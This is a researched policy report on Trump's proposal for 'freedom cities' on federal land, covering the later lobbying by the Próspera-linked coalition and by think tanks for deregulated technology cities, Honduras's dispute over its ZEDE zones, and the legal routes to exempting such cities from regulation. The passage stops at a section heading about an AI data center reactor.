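# Trump's Freedom Cities Proposal and the Lobbying for Deregulated Technology Cities in the United States

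## What Trump proposed in 2023

In March 2023, Donald Trump, then running for the 2024 Republican nomination, proposed chartering up to ten new "freedom cities" on undeveloped federal land, with a national contest to pick the plans. Six weeks later he added that the cities would have much lighter federal rules than the rest of the country. That addition drew most of the later interest. In 2025, several think tanks and a group with ties to the Honduran startup city Próspera lobbied for cities where companies could develop biotechnology, nuclear power and other advanced technology with less regulation. *Despite some outside activity, Trump hasn't moved to advance 'freedom cities'* (Headley, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no bill in Congress that mentioned the cities and rated the promise "Stalled".

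### Federal land, charter cities and special zones

The federal government owns about 640 million acres, or 28% of the land in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Land Ownership* (2026). Most of it is in the West, where federal agencies hold 79.8% of Nevada, compared with 0.3% of Connecticut. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, manages the most, at 244.4 million acres. More than 99% of that is in Alaska and the 11 contiguous western states. The Forest Service manages another 193.1 million acres, and wildlife refuges and national parks account for most of the rest. Since Trump's campaign ruled out national parks and "other natural treasures", BLM land is the obvious place to look for sites.

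The campaign also described hundreds of millions of federal acres as "empty", presumably because few people live on them. But the law requires the BLM to manage its land for many uses, including grazing, timber, mining, energy and recreation. A new city would usually displace an existing use, even if it displaced no residents.

Giving federal land to settlers was once ordinary policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 1.29 billion acres left federal ownership between 1781 and 2024. About 816 million of those acres went to private owners, including railroads and families who claimed farms under the Homestead Act of 1862, nearly all of it before 1940. In the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, Congress declared that the remaining public land would generally stay in federal ownership. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate and dispose of federal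 property. To reopen the frontier, as Trump proposes, a president would therefore have to work within existing land laws or get Congress to pass new ones.

Two older ideas, charter cities and seasteading, influenced the proposal, or at least what its supporters made of it. A charter city is a new city whose founding document gives it different rules from the country around it. The economist Paul Romer popularized the idea in a 2009 TED talk. Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, contrasts Romer's aim with that of the Seasteading Institute, whose founders wanted to build new societies in international waters to test which form of government worked best. Romer cared more about bringing better institutions to poorer countries. *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (2025), published by the political science site Good Authority, examines Próspera, on the island of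 Roatán, as a working example.

A special economic zone is an area inside a country where different tax, trade or business rules apply. Such zones are common, but few come near the size or scope of a city. A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group that favours such zones, gives a political reason. A small business park can avoid industries with strong lobbies, but a zone that grows toward a full city is bound to meet opposition from several of them. This would apply to freedom cities, because a place with hundreds of thousands of residents would need housing, hospitals, power and building trades, all of which have established interests.

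In his March 2023 speech, Trump used the word "charter" but did not mention charter cities or special zones. A charter can be just the document that incorporates a town, so it is impossible to tell from the speech whether he meant the word in Romer's sense.

### The video of 3 March 2023

Trump made the proposal in a video from Agenda47, the series that set out his platform for a second term. He released the video on a Friday, the day before he was due to speak at the Conservative Political Action Conference. TheWrap's *Donald Trump Calls for ‘Freedom Cities,’ Flying Cars and Baby Bonuses* reported the same day that it ran for just under four minutes, and the cities took up only a small part of it.

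In a video transcribed on his campaign's *Agenda47* (2023) page, Trump opens with the settlement of the continent, the interstate highways and the satellite network, and complains that the country "has lost its boldness". He notes that the federal government owns almost a third of the nation's land, and proposes a contest to charter up to ten new cities and "award them to the best proposals for development". He says the cities will reopen the frontier and give hundreds of thousands of people "a new shot at home ownership". He gives no further details of the plan, but the written summary beside the transcript adds that the sites would be undeveloped and that each city would be roughly the size of the District of Columbia.

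He moves next to "another big opportunity", vertical-takeoff-and-landing vehicles for families and individuals, in which he wants America to beat China. The press called them flying cars, and some reports put them in the new cities. Comic Sands, an entertainment site, wrote that commuters in the freedom cities could get around in them. Trump drew no such link. The one place he connected with the vehicles was rural America, which he said they would make richer. (Mollman (2023), in *Donald Trump wants flying cars. Elon Musk says they’re a dumb idea*, set this plank against the view of Musk, who had criticised flying cars before.)

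The remaining proposals are also separate from the cities. A manufacturing initiative would turn "forgotten communities" into "hives of industry", which must mean places that already exist. Trump also promises cheaper cars and single-family homes, and says he will ask Congress for "baby bonuses" to start a new baby boom. He challenges all 50 governors to join a beautification campaign that would remove ugly buildings and put up monuments to American heroes. He closes by promising to keep "all of these new places" safe and praising the police.

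### How much land ten cities would take

The campaign's written figure for the land is easy to check. The Congressional Research Service gives the area of the District of Columbia as 39,040 acres, or 61 square miles. Then:

- 10 × 39,040 acres = 390,400 acres, or 610 square miles
- 390,400 ÷ 640,000,000 ≈ 0.061%

That matches the 0.06% in the Trump campaign's summary. Measured against BLM land alone, the share rises to about 0.16%.

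Trump's spoken description was less precise than the written one. The campaign's transcript has him asking for "just a fraction [of] one half of one percent" of federal land, with brackets marking the "of" as a later addition. Comic Sands transcribed the phrase as "just a fraction, one half of one percent". Half of one percent of 640 million acres is 3.2 million acres, or 5,000 square miles, enough for about 82 cities the size of Washington. Ten such cities would need about an eighth of that area, so Trump's statement is accurate with the "of" but overstates his plan eightfold without it. The written figure is the better guide to what the campaign had in mind.

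The area would be ample for the number of people he mentioned. Even if "hundreds of thousands" of families meant half a million, ten cities of this size would average only about 1.3 households per acre. The harder question is whether a particular site has water, roads or employers nearby, which a percentage of all federal land doesn't show.

### The promise of deregulation came in April

In the March video, Trump did not promise to exempt the cities from anything. Neither the speech nor the campaign's summary contains the word "regulation" or mentions biotechnology or AI. Pharmaceuticals appear once, in the summary's list of Chinese imports that Trump wanted to phase out.

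Trump added deregulation to the proposal on 14 April 2023, in a second video that was mostly about federal rules in general. He says he will again require agencies to eliminate two old regulations for every new one, cap the total cost of regulation, and bring independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission under presidential authority. Only one sentence, near the end, deals with the cities. In the transcript on the Trump campaign's *Agenda47* (2023) page, he promises an "ultra-streamlined federal regulatory framework specifically for Freedom Cities". It would make them "true frontiers for the return of U.S. manufacturing, the invention of new industries", and for economic opportunity and affordable living.

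Most of what followed drew on this one sentence. It links manufacturing to the cities, which the March speech had not done, and "new industries" is the closest Trump comes in either video to the technology hubs that advocates later described. He does not name an industry, statute or agency. He promises a federal framework but does not mention state law or local zoning, which govern much of what a builder may do.

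Later accounts often confuse the contents of the two videos. Headley describes the 2023 promise as ten "deregulated" cities where businesses could focus on technological innovation. NOTUS's *Trump Moved Aggressively to Fulfill Some Campaign Promises. Others Are Still Waiting*, a review of all 43 Agenda47 videos, attributes the deregulation to the March plan. An article in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, says Trump proposed the cities in March 2023 to revive manufacturing and encourage a baby boom. The manufacturing goal comes from the April video, and he never connected the baby boom with the cities.

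Advocates made the same kind of mistake. Lutter and Mason (2025), in *Build the Presidio Freedom City*, wrote that Trump had called in March 2023 for hubs of "emerging technologies", a phrase that appears nowhere in the transcript. *Freedom Cities* (2025), a paper from the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes charter cities, misdates the "Quantum Leap" speech to May. The wrong date does little harm, but the first error makes a deregulated technology city look like Trump's original promise, which was about land and houses.

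### What neither video settles

The two transcripts don't give enough detail to carry out the proposal. Trump does not say whether a freedom city would be governed by an elected council, a federal official or the developer that won the contest, or whether its residents would still belong to the surrounding state. He promises a streamlined framework but does not name any law he would lift. Supporters drew up their own list in draft legislation, which Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* described in April 2025.

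Trump gave equally few details about the contest. He named no judges, set no criteria and did not say who could enter. The winner would receive a charter, but he left it unclear whether the land would come with it, by sale, by lease or as a gift. He also did not mention asking Congress for legislation to create the cities. He was plainly thinking about which promises needed legislation, because he said in the March video that he would ask Congress for the baby bonuses, and in April that he would ask it to make the two-for-one rule permanent.

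In March, Trump talked of awarding charters to the best development proposals, which sounds like private building. In the next sentence he said, "We'll actually build new cities in our country again", which sounds like a public works programme. Bradner, Holmes and Wallace noted in *Trump proposes building 10 ‘freedom cities’ and flying cars*, a CNN report, that he had not explained how he would pay for any of it, at a time when Republicans in Washington were trying to cut spending.

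California struggled to pay for a similar project, the planned farm colonies that the historians Daniela Blei and Tamara Venit-Shelton describe in *History suggests there won't be enough political will for 'freedom cities'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The first colony, at Durham, cost more than double the $260,000 that the legislature had set aside. The second, at Delhi, cost $2.5 million in four years before the state gave up in 1924. The comparison is loose because those were public projects for small farmers and they failed during a farm depression. A private developer might pay for a freedom city instead, but Trump did not say that one would.

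### Reactions during the primary campaign

Much of the first coverage treated the plan as a curiosity. CNN compared it to *The Jetsons*, the cartoon about a family with a flying car, and Mother Jones, a left-wing magazine, joked that Trump was going to become an urbanist. Chris Rupkey, an economist at the research firm FwdBonds, told CNN that he saw "some interesting ideas here" but that a country with more than $31 trillion of debt could not afford them. Rupkey assumed that the government would pay, which the speech did not rule out.

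The debate among conservatives and libertarians was about planning. Britschgi found "half a good idea" in the proposal in *The decent idea buried in Trump's goofy 'freedom cities' plan*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. *Freedom Cities* (2023), an opinion piece in Splice Today, raised more concern, noting that the achievements Trump held up as models, such as the interstate highways, were works of federal planning. Solis (2023), in *Trump's Ambitious "Freedom Cities" Are Just What America Needs*, an article for a conservative association of older Americans, drew the opposite lesson from history and argued that great construction projects can revive a society. Even the charter city movement was not convinced at first. The newsletter Morning Brief includes Jeffrey Mason of the Charter Cities Institute among the early sceptics of March 2023, though by January 2025 he was co-writing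 the case for a freedom city in San Francisco's Presidio.

The sharpest attack came from the campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and Trump's main rival for the nomination. His rapid response director, Christina Pushaw, wrote on Twitter that the plan amounted to "15-minute cities on federal lands" and that the World Economic Forum had inspired it. Business Insider's *A top DeSantis aide battled with Trump's team over his 'Soviet' plan* (2023) reported the exchange on 1 June. A 15-minute city is an urban planning idea in which residents can reach most daily necessities within a 15-minute walk or bicycle ride. Some conservatives and conspiracy theorists believed it was a scheme by global elites to take away people's cars and confine them to their districts, a theory Pushaw repeated. She called the proposal "Soviet dystopian nonsense". The Tea Party activist Sonnie Johnson had made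 a similar charge on Fox News earlier in the year.

Nothing in either transcript supports the comparison. Trump wanted single-family homes and cheaper cars, and he didn't mention walking distances or the World Economic Forum. An anonymous Republican consultant close to the campaign told Business Insider in March that Trump came up with the idea himself and was probably inspired by Saudi Arabia's desert cities, but this is one person's guess.

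Pushaw's better argument was against cities planned and built by the federal government. Trump had said "we'll actually build new cities" without explaining who "we" were. Americans had fought over federally built towns before, when Franklin Roosevelt's administration proposed 100 "greenbelt towns" on the edges of large cities in 1935. It built three. Opponents called them "socialist colonies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer essay, and Congress ended their funding in 1938.

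Trump's aides defended the April version of the plan on the Trump War Room, a Twitter account that they ran. They called Pushaw's opening claim about 15-minute cities "cuckoo" and described freedom cities as "the opposite of globalism". They said Trump had proposed cities with "ultra-low regs and no leftist insanity" as centres for bringing manufacturing home. Pushaw replied by asking why Trump would not bring it back to existing American cities. Trump had proposed something close to that in the March video, for what he called "forgotten communities". The aides' description did not mention home ownership, the purpose Trump had given for the new cities in March. Within three months of the first video, his campaign was presenting the cities mainly as places with fewer rules.

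## Who lobbied for deregulated cities, and what came of it

On 7 March 2025, WIRED published *'Startup City' Groups Say They're Meeting Trump Officials to Push for Deregulated 'Freedom Cities'*. Several groups were drafting a bill for Congress and said they were discussing it with the Trump administration. One was the Freedom Cities Coalition, whose representatives included Trey Goff, the chief of staff of Próspera. Goff told WIRED that the administration had been "very receptive".

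That phrase was widely repeated, but it comes from Goff, whose employer stood to gain from the law he was promoting. The meetings probably took place, since NOTUS wrote in January 2026 that the administration had reportedly shown interest in the plans and met people about them. Goff is the only source for how warmly officials responded.

### What the coalition asked for

*Plans for Deregulated "Freedom Cities" Moving Forward*, a New American article that drew on WIRED's reporting, reports that the coalition wanted cities where companies could run human longevity trials, start up nuclear reactors and build infrastructure without government approval. Goff gave construction as an example, explaining that builders could skip environmental review, according to *Unregulated tech tests* on the German technology news site heise online. All three industries often need federal approval or review before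 work can begin.

The coalition publicly warned that the country could lose millions of jobs and its global lead unless it modernised its regulation. heise online objected that this argument did not mention how regulation protects people.

The plan drew criticism from both the right and the left. The New American, which belongs to the far-right John Birch Society, described the cities as "privately controlled corporate enclaves". On the left, Anselmi (2025) argued in the New Republic article *Trump's "Freedom Cities" Are a Devious Scam* that they would bring back company towns, in which one employer owned nearly everything.

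### Who paid for Próspera

Goff is the most direct link between the coalition and Próspera, because he spoke for the coalition and was part of Próspera's management. The next most direct link is NeWay Capital, the investment company of Erick Brimen, the Venezuelan-born businessman who founded Próspera and was also part of its management.

The link to Silicon Valley's billionaires is less direct and runs through Pronomos Capital, a venture-capital firm that invests in charter cities. Its founder, Patri Friedman, told Reuters that his investors included Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Shervin Pishevar. The resulting Reuters report, *Greenland ‘Freedom City’?* (Levy and Ulmer, 2025), adds that Pronomos helped finance Próspera. Investing through a fund doesn't make Thiel or Andreessen the owner of Próspera, though *Próspera* (El Mostrador, 2026), an article from a Chilean news site, calls it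 "Peter Thiel's private city" in its headline.

Some critics go further and trace Trump's promise to these investors. Duran (2024), in *Trump's weird new 'freedom cities' and the Network State cult*, called the plan a "bow to Peter Thiel" and to the network state movement, which hopes to turn online communities into self-governing territories. Duran was right that Thiel and Andreessen were funding Pronomos. But investors can like a politician's idea without having suggested it, and the March 2023 speech emphasized land and houses, which doesn't sound like their work.

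The connection between Próspera and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is less clear. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article on a left-wing Spanish site, names him with Thiel as a leader of the venture funds that back Próspera's model. Levy and Ulmer of Reuters report that a fund Altman launched with his brothers invested in Praxis, a venture that wants to build a new city. Pronomos has funded both Praxis and Próspera, but this does not show that Altman invested in Próspera. heise online says that Altman and Thiel funded Minicircle, a biotech startup based in Próspera. That would make Altman a backer of one company in the zone, but it would not establish that he wants freedom cities, as the article's headline claims.

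### How Próspera regulates business

Próspera, which Brimen founded in 2017 through a company incorporated in Delaware, opened around 2020. Good Authority puts its membership at about 2,000, including "e-residents", many of whom paid a fee to register a business there without moving to the island. Private armed guards serve as police, and three retired judges from Arizona arbitrate disputes in place of a court.

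Próspera has no fixed rulebook for business and no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the United States. A company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It chooses an existing set of regulations or writes its own.
2. It buys "regulatory insurance", which combines ordinary liability cover with bonds that pay out if its employees' misconduct causes damage.
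3. It brings its product or treatment to market.

The insurer therefore fills much of a regulator's role. Because it would have to pay for injuries, it has a reason to refuse a company that is likely to cause them. It has much less reason to check whether a treatment works, because a harmless injection that does nothing will produce few claims. The FDA, by contrast, requires evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe.

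Minicircle used this freedom to offer a gene therapy meant to slow ageing by raising the body's level of follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Only a controlled trial could establish whether such a therapy slows ageing. Good Authority reports a price of around $25,000 for a single gene therapy at a Próspera clinic. Friedman, whose fund helped pay for the city, has had gene therapy there, had the bacteria in his mouth replaced and had his Tesla key implanted in his hand.

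Próspera has an elected council of nine. Each resident has a vote for some of the seats, and landowners, including companies, get additional votes for every square metre they own. At one vote per square metre, a company with one hectare would have 10,000 votes.

Honduras's other surviving zone, Ciudad Morazán, has no elected body. One owner rents out every building on three-month leases and doesn't renew them for people who cause trouble. The zone's founder, an Italian businessman, copied many of Próspera's regulations but designed the place for Honduran workers. It was planned for 9,000 residents and had 200 in 2023. Residents can't buy homes there, which makes it a poor precedent for a promise about home ownership.

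### Honduras tries to close the zones

Honduras's zones were in legal trouble before Próspera existed. The country passed its first charter city law in 2011, with Paul Romer as an adviser, and the Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012 for placing territory outside the government's control. That December, Congress removed four of the judges who had voted against the law. In 2013, Congress amended the constitution and passed a similar law under a new name. The new zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, could have their own laws, taxes, police and courts.

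Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress during this episode, later became president, and Hondurans came to associate the zones with his government. In February 2022, less than a month after he left office, police arrested him at the request of the United States, which accused him of drug trafficking. Congress unanimously repealed the ZEDE law the same year. It also passed a constitutional amendment to abolish the existing zones, but never ratified it. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the constitutional changes that the law was based on.

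Próspera and its affiliates had already filed an arbitration claim at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes at the end of 2022. They sought almost $11 billion for lost future returns, an amount that Good Authority compares to a third of Honduras's GDP. The claim comes to more than $5 million for each of Próspera's 2,000 residents and e-residents, so nearly all of it must rest on the growth Próspera expected.

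The dispute continued after the repeal and the ruling. El Mostrador reported in June 2026 that Próspera was consolidating its hold on land in Roatán while the arbitration, now put at $10.7 billion, moved ahead. Honduras had left the World Bank's arbitration centre by then, but it rejoined on 16 August. *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026), a Rio Times report, describes the return as a message to foreign investors. But *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still listed the zones as legally void in late September.

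The dispute became a criminal matter that same month. Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor, and Dagoberto Aspra, the Honduran state's chief lawyer, objected that the appointment had no basis in Honduran law. Aspra's office at first considered talks with Próspera, according to *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026). It instead filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reported on 21 September.

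Próspera responded the next day by proposing talks with Aspra's office and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council had asked for similar talks a few days earlier. In Sarmiento (2026), *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, the council's director, Gabriela Castellanos, calls the court's ruling a starting point that leaves other matters to resolve. Tercera Información reported in October that popular movements were mobilising against what it saw as a new offensive to privatise parts of the country.

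### What Honduras means for an American city

Critics and supporters of Próspera draw opposite lessons from this history. Good Authority calls Próspera a cautionary tale, because tying political power to money turned residents into customers and left the government with little ability to protect their rights. Romer said it was "not even close" to a model anyone would recommend for developing a country.

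Próspera argues in its arbitration claim that Honduras invited investors in under one set of rules and then took the rules away. This suggests that such cities need firmer legal protection. The argument has some merit, because the repeal and the court ruling did the most serious damage to Próspera's prospects, and few businesses would thrive under a threat of abolition. But the Honduran Congress got its second law only after removing judges who had blocked the first, so investors had reason to expect that a later government might not respect it.

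An American freedom city would start from a stronger legal position if Congress created it openly. But a later Congress could still repeal the law, and a city whose whole appeal was its exemptions would be very vulnerable to that. Próspera's representatives also had a more immediate goal than promoting freedom cities. They were lobbying the US government to impose sanctions if Honduras kept trying to abolish the zones.

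### The think tanks

A second lobby, centred on the Frontier Foundation, had begun work before WIRED's report. The foundation advocates new special economic zones across the United States. It announced its support for Trump's plan on 27 November, three weeks after the election (Frontier Foundation, 2024). In the announcement, Mark Lutter said that freedom cities could be "the most important tool for regulatory reform in decades".

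Lutter also founded the Charter Cities Institute, one of the foundation's two main partners. The other is the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a long-established conservative think tank in Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation, which works on technology policy, has also supported the idea. Because Lutter is involved in two of these organisations, there are somewhat fewer independent supporters than organisations.

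The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) probably gave the idea the most credibility. Michael Carroll of The Wilderness Society, a conservation group that opposes the plan, told Bloomberg Government that Republican lawmakers take the institute seriously, and called the push "a real threat to federal public lands". AEI was mainly interested in housing, and wanted the government to sell land for homes near existing towns first and leave new cities until later in the century. Edward Pinto, who helps run its housing centre, thought combining the land sales with new cities would win more support, because small builders would gain early and large developers later.

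The Frontier Foundation's plans were closer to those of the Próspera group. Nick Allen, one of the foundation's founders, described cities that would each specialise in an industry, as Detroit did in cars. One would make semiconductors, and others would focus on defence, drones, advanced materials, biotechnology or nuclear energy. A foundation memo put the average city at 50,000 acres, about 28% more than Trump's campaign had suggested. The foundation was also working with Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, on a legal basis for exempting the cities from most federal law.

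The two lobbies wanted similar exemptions. The coalition could point to a working example, though it had led to lawsuits. The think tanks, none of which was suing a foreign government, had maps, memos and better connections among Republicans.

### The Greenland idea

In April 2025 Levy and Ulmer reported that some technology investors were promoting a freedom city in Greenland, which Trump wanted to acquire from Denmark. One of their sources described a possible hub for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, space launches, small nuclear reactors and high-speed rail. Three people familiar with the discussions said that Ken Howery, Trump's choice for ambassador to Denmark, took the idea seriously. Howery, who co-founded a venture-capital firm with Thiel, declined to comment.

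Two of the sources said that Thiel and Andreessen supported a Greenland outpost. Thiel's spokesman denied that Thiel was involved in "any plans or discussions regarding Greenland", and Reuters could not determine whether either man was lobbying for it. Dryden Brown, a co-founder of Praxis, was the most visible supporter and had flown to Greenland in 2024. He thought its harsh climate would make it a good place to practice for a settlement on Mars. Praxis had announced $525 million in financing for a new city the previous October, but not specifically for one in Greenland.

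This had little to do with what Trump promised in 2023. Greenland is not US federal land, and its 57,000 people govern themselves under Danish sovereignty. Polls showed they overwhelmingly opposed joining the United States. The United States would have had to acquire Greenland before a freedom city could be built there, and Reuters described even the talks about a city as at an early stage.

### No bill and no site

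The BLM would have to supply most of the land for freedom cities, but its acting director, Jon Raby, told Bloomberg Government in April 2025 that the agency had not seen any specific proposal for them and was concentrating on the housing needs of existing cities. A month earlier, Goff had described the administration as receptive. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have listened politely to the pitch without passing it on to the BLM.

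By January 2026, a person familiar with the discussions had told NOTUS that the idea seemed dormant. Asked about freedom cities and other difficult promises, a senior White House official replied, "I don't know… I'd like to", and added that the administration intended to do everything it had promised. When asked whether it was working with the White House, AEI's housing centre said only that it would be happy to see its proposal taken up.

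PolitiFact then rated the promise "Stalled" on 10 February. Headley found no mention of freedom cities by Trump since 2023, or by the White House since he returned to office. The Frontier Foundation disagreed, calling the cities a White House priority and a "bipartisan priority within Congress". It added, "Discussions are happening. Drafts are circulating. This promise will be fulfilled." Congress's website shows no such bill. Private drafts, or legislation that creates such cities under another name, could still exist, but the lack of a bill is hard to reconcile with the claim of a bipartisan priority. The outside activity that Headley cited, from WIRED and Reuters, was also ten or eleven months old.

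In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that three think tanks, the Frontier Foundation, AEI and the Charter Cities Institute, were pressing the administration to announce the first sites on 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. After the holiday, PolitiFact still listed the promise as "Stalled". It had said it would revise the rating if legislation or an executive order appeared.

The closest thing to progress since then concerns land in general. In November, *Advocates call Interior Department's new strategic plan 'a death sentence'* (Merzbach and Erblat, 2026) reported that the plan calls for selling public land and producing more energy. Such sales could one day supply a site, but being willing to sell land is far from deciding to charter a city on it. By early December 2026, no freedom city bill, executive order or chosen site had become public.

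## How a freedom city would be exempted from regulation, and who would govern it

Trey Goff told WIRED that the Freedom Cities Coalition had briefed White House officials on three ways to create freedom cities: compacts between states, federal enclaves and executive orders. The president could issue an executive order without Congress, but only Congress can lift most of the federal rules.

### Compacts, enclaves and executive orders

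An interstate compact is a binding agreement between states. In Goff's version, described in Gil Duran's *Network State Unveils Push for Corporate Dystopia Cities* (The Nerd Reich), two or more states would set aside territory and agree on its taxes and regulations. Congress's approval would give the compact the force of federal law. The coalition wanted Congress to consent in advance rather than vote on each city. Investors would probably like that a state can't leave a compact as easily as it can repeal a law.

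An interstate compact could easily exempt a freedom city from state rules, since the states would be giving up their own rules. Exempting it from federal rules would be harder, because Congress would have to specify which drug, nuclear or environmental laws the states could suspend. A Congress willing to do that could create the cities itself. The states would also have to find the land, as they have no power to set aside Bureau of Land Management land.

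Conservatives had proposed similar districts before. In December 2016 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, introduced a compact for "Prosperity Districts", according to ALEC Exposed's *Prosperity States Model Policy*. A 2017 Arizona bill, *compact; prosperity districts*, would have given each district a fixed list of powers and barred every other government body from using those powers there.

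The second route is a federal enclave, which is federal land where state law largely does not apply, as on many military bases. BLM land is not normally an enclave (University of Utah, *Public lands are not “enclaves” and other errors in the report*), but Congress can override state law on BLM land. The Supreme Court held in 1917 that the federal government can "prohibit absolutely or fix terms on which its property can be used", and that it does not need a state to cede jurisdiction first.

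Enclave status removes only state law, though, so a company testing a drug on an army base still needs the FDA's permission. This route looks the most likely to survive a court challenge, but it depends entirely on Congress, which would have to write the federal exemptions into the same statute. That statute would probably need 60 votes in the Senate.

The president could act alone by executive order, but the order could only tell agencies to use powers they already have. The American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom City* (2025) argues that the 1976 land law already lets the BLM sell land for the "expansion of communities". That may work for small parcels, but large transfers need an act of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government. An order also can't repeal the Clean Water Act or stop a state from enforcing its own laws, and the next president could revoke it.

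Still, in some industries the government can do a lot with its existing powers, without creating a freedom city. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on reactor testing that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. OPB's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) quotes Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company was not in the resulting pilot program: "We haven't done anything this fast, basically ever".

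### Tom W. Bell's draft act

Tom W. Bell, the Frontier Foundation's legal expert, was working on the idea well before Trump's speech. In an article summarized by Chapman University (2017), he proposed special economic zones on BLM and other federal land. The government would raise money by selling exemptions from selected taxes, laws and regulations. According to FEE's profile *Tom W. Bell*, he also created Ulex, an open-source legal system that Próspera used in its legal code, and advises Pronomos Capital. Pronomos is one of Próspera's backers.

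Bell bases his plan on the Constitution's property clause, which lets Congress make the rules for land the government owns. His draft Freedom Cities Act, described in The Colorado Sun (2025), also relies on weaker authorities. One is the promise in the Constitution's preamble to "promote the general Welfare, and secure the Blessings of Liberty", which gives Congress no powers. Another is the Antiquities Act of 1906, an odd basis for a city because it lets presidents protect historic and scientific sites as national monuments.

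The federal government would keep ownership of the land. Bell told Bloomberg Government that Congress could create a trust and split the title, so that the government would still own the land and set the rules while companies and individuals also held title. The Colorado Sun reported that under the draft, developers would get 99-year leases and could not buy the land. Federal ownership would avoid county control, including zoning, which would apply to much of the land if the government sold it. But it could also leave families owning houses on leased land, which is less than the home ownership Trump promised.

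Richards (2025), writing for a volunteer-run activist paper in Grand Junction, Colorado, obtained a copy of the draft. He quotes a clause under which state law "shall be preempted" inside a freedom city, meaning that federal law would override it. He also lists federal laws that could be "waived, modified or adjusted":

- the Internal Revenue Code
- the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act
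- the Fair Labor Standards Act, the Davis-Bacon Act on construction wages, and the workplace safety law
- the Affordable Care Act

Bloomberg Government described Bell's cities as completely exempt from nearly all federal environmental, healthcare and labor laws, but the wording Richards quotes would allow a city to get some exemptions and not others. A board representing the Commerce, Treasury and Interior departments would decide. Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis* reports that the board alone would approve or deny applications from developers, who would "establish, operate, and maintain" the cities. Bell wants the three departments' secretaries to govern. They serve at the president's pleasure, so a new president could appoint secretaries who revoked the exemptions.

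A city would practise "self-regulation" day to day under the board's oversight. Residents could vote on issues within their city, but Dwell reports that they could not vote in state elections. Bell said states would have almost as little power there as they have over a military base, though the federal government would pay them to maintain the infrastructure around each city.

The ban on voting in state elections might also prevent residents from voting for Congress. Under the Constitution, people can vote for Congress if they qualify to vote for the larger house of their state legislature. In *Evans v. Cornman* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not deny the vote to people living on a federal enclave, partly because so much state law still affected them. Much less state law would affect residents of a freedom city, so the ruling might not protect them.

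Kevin Bommer of the Colorado Municipal League told The Colorado Sun that state and federal laws "can't just be waved away". But Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, told Bloomberg Government that Congress had often exempted projects from environmental statutes, and that exempting freedom cities on federal land would be "at a whole other scale, but within their authority". In 2005 Congress set a precedent for leaving the choice to an official when it let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that would slow the building of border barriers. Mergen was talking about land and environmental law, so the voting ban would need a separate defence.

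### The Charter Cities Institute's waiver plan

Mark Lutter proposed a milder exemption in the Charter Cities Institute's February 2025 paper. The heads of agencies such as the Department of Health and Human Services and the Federal Aviation Administration could waive or speed up certain rules inside a freedom city. Other federal rules would mostly stay in force. A White House task force would identify sites and give final approval.

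The main exception is NEPA, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Lutter recommends waiving it entirely. He also proposes a one-year deadline for environmental reviews, which would be unnecessary if no reviews were required. New building codes would replace local zoning, and permits would arrive within sixty days.

Lutter's proposal goes further than Bell's by allowing private landowners to turn their property into a freedom city and towns to vote to become one. The Constitution's property clause covers only federal property, so Congress would need another basis for this, probably its power over interstate commerce. Mergen's opinion is about federal land and would not settle whether Congress could do it.

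Lutter told The Colorado Sun in June 2025 that a good plan would have several layers of veto. He said of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, that if he distrusted a project, "He gets to veto it". That veto would be a real check, but Lutter's February recommendations do not include it. It would also be hard to reconcile with Bell's draft, unless it applied only before a city was established.

### A first human trial of a gene therapy

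Suppose a company has tested a gene therapy in animals and wants to give it to people for the first time. Under ordinary law, it sends the FDA its laboratory results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an independent ethics board must approve the trial. The studies and manufacturing work needed to satisfy the agency take longer than this formal review.

Lutter's plan would keep part of this. He wants "biotech sandboxes" that shorten early trials of mRNA and AI-based therapies by one to two years, once a company has shown in preclinical tests that the therapy is safe. A gene therapy might qualify if the health secretary agreed. He would also accept approvals from European and Japanese regulators, but a treatment never tested on people would have no such approval. He estimates that developing a new drug takes 8 to 15 years, so the sandbox would cut the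 total by about 7% to 25%.

Bell's draft makes it less clear whether the company would need FDA approval. The coalition wants trials to go ahead without it, but the federal drug law is missing from the lists that Richards and Bloomberg Government published. If the board's power is limited to the laws on those lists, the company would still need approval. If its power is broader, the board could remove the FDA's review and leave safety to self-regulation, perhaps through insurers, as in Próspera.

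A patient harmed by the therapy might also have trouble suing, because most American injury law is state law, which the draft would override. The city would need its own legal code, such as Ulex. The company would still need FDA approval to sell the therapy in the rest of the country.

### A small reactor for an AI data center

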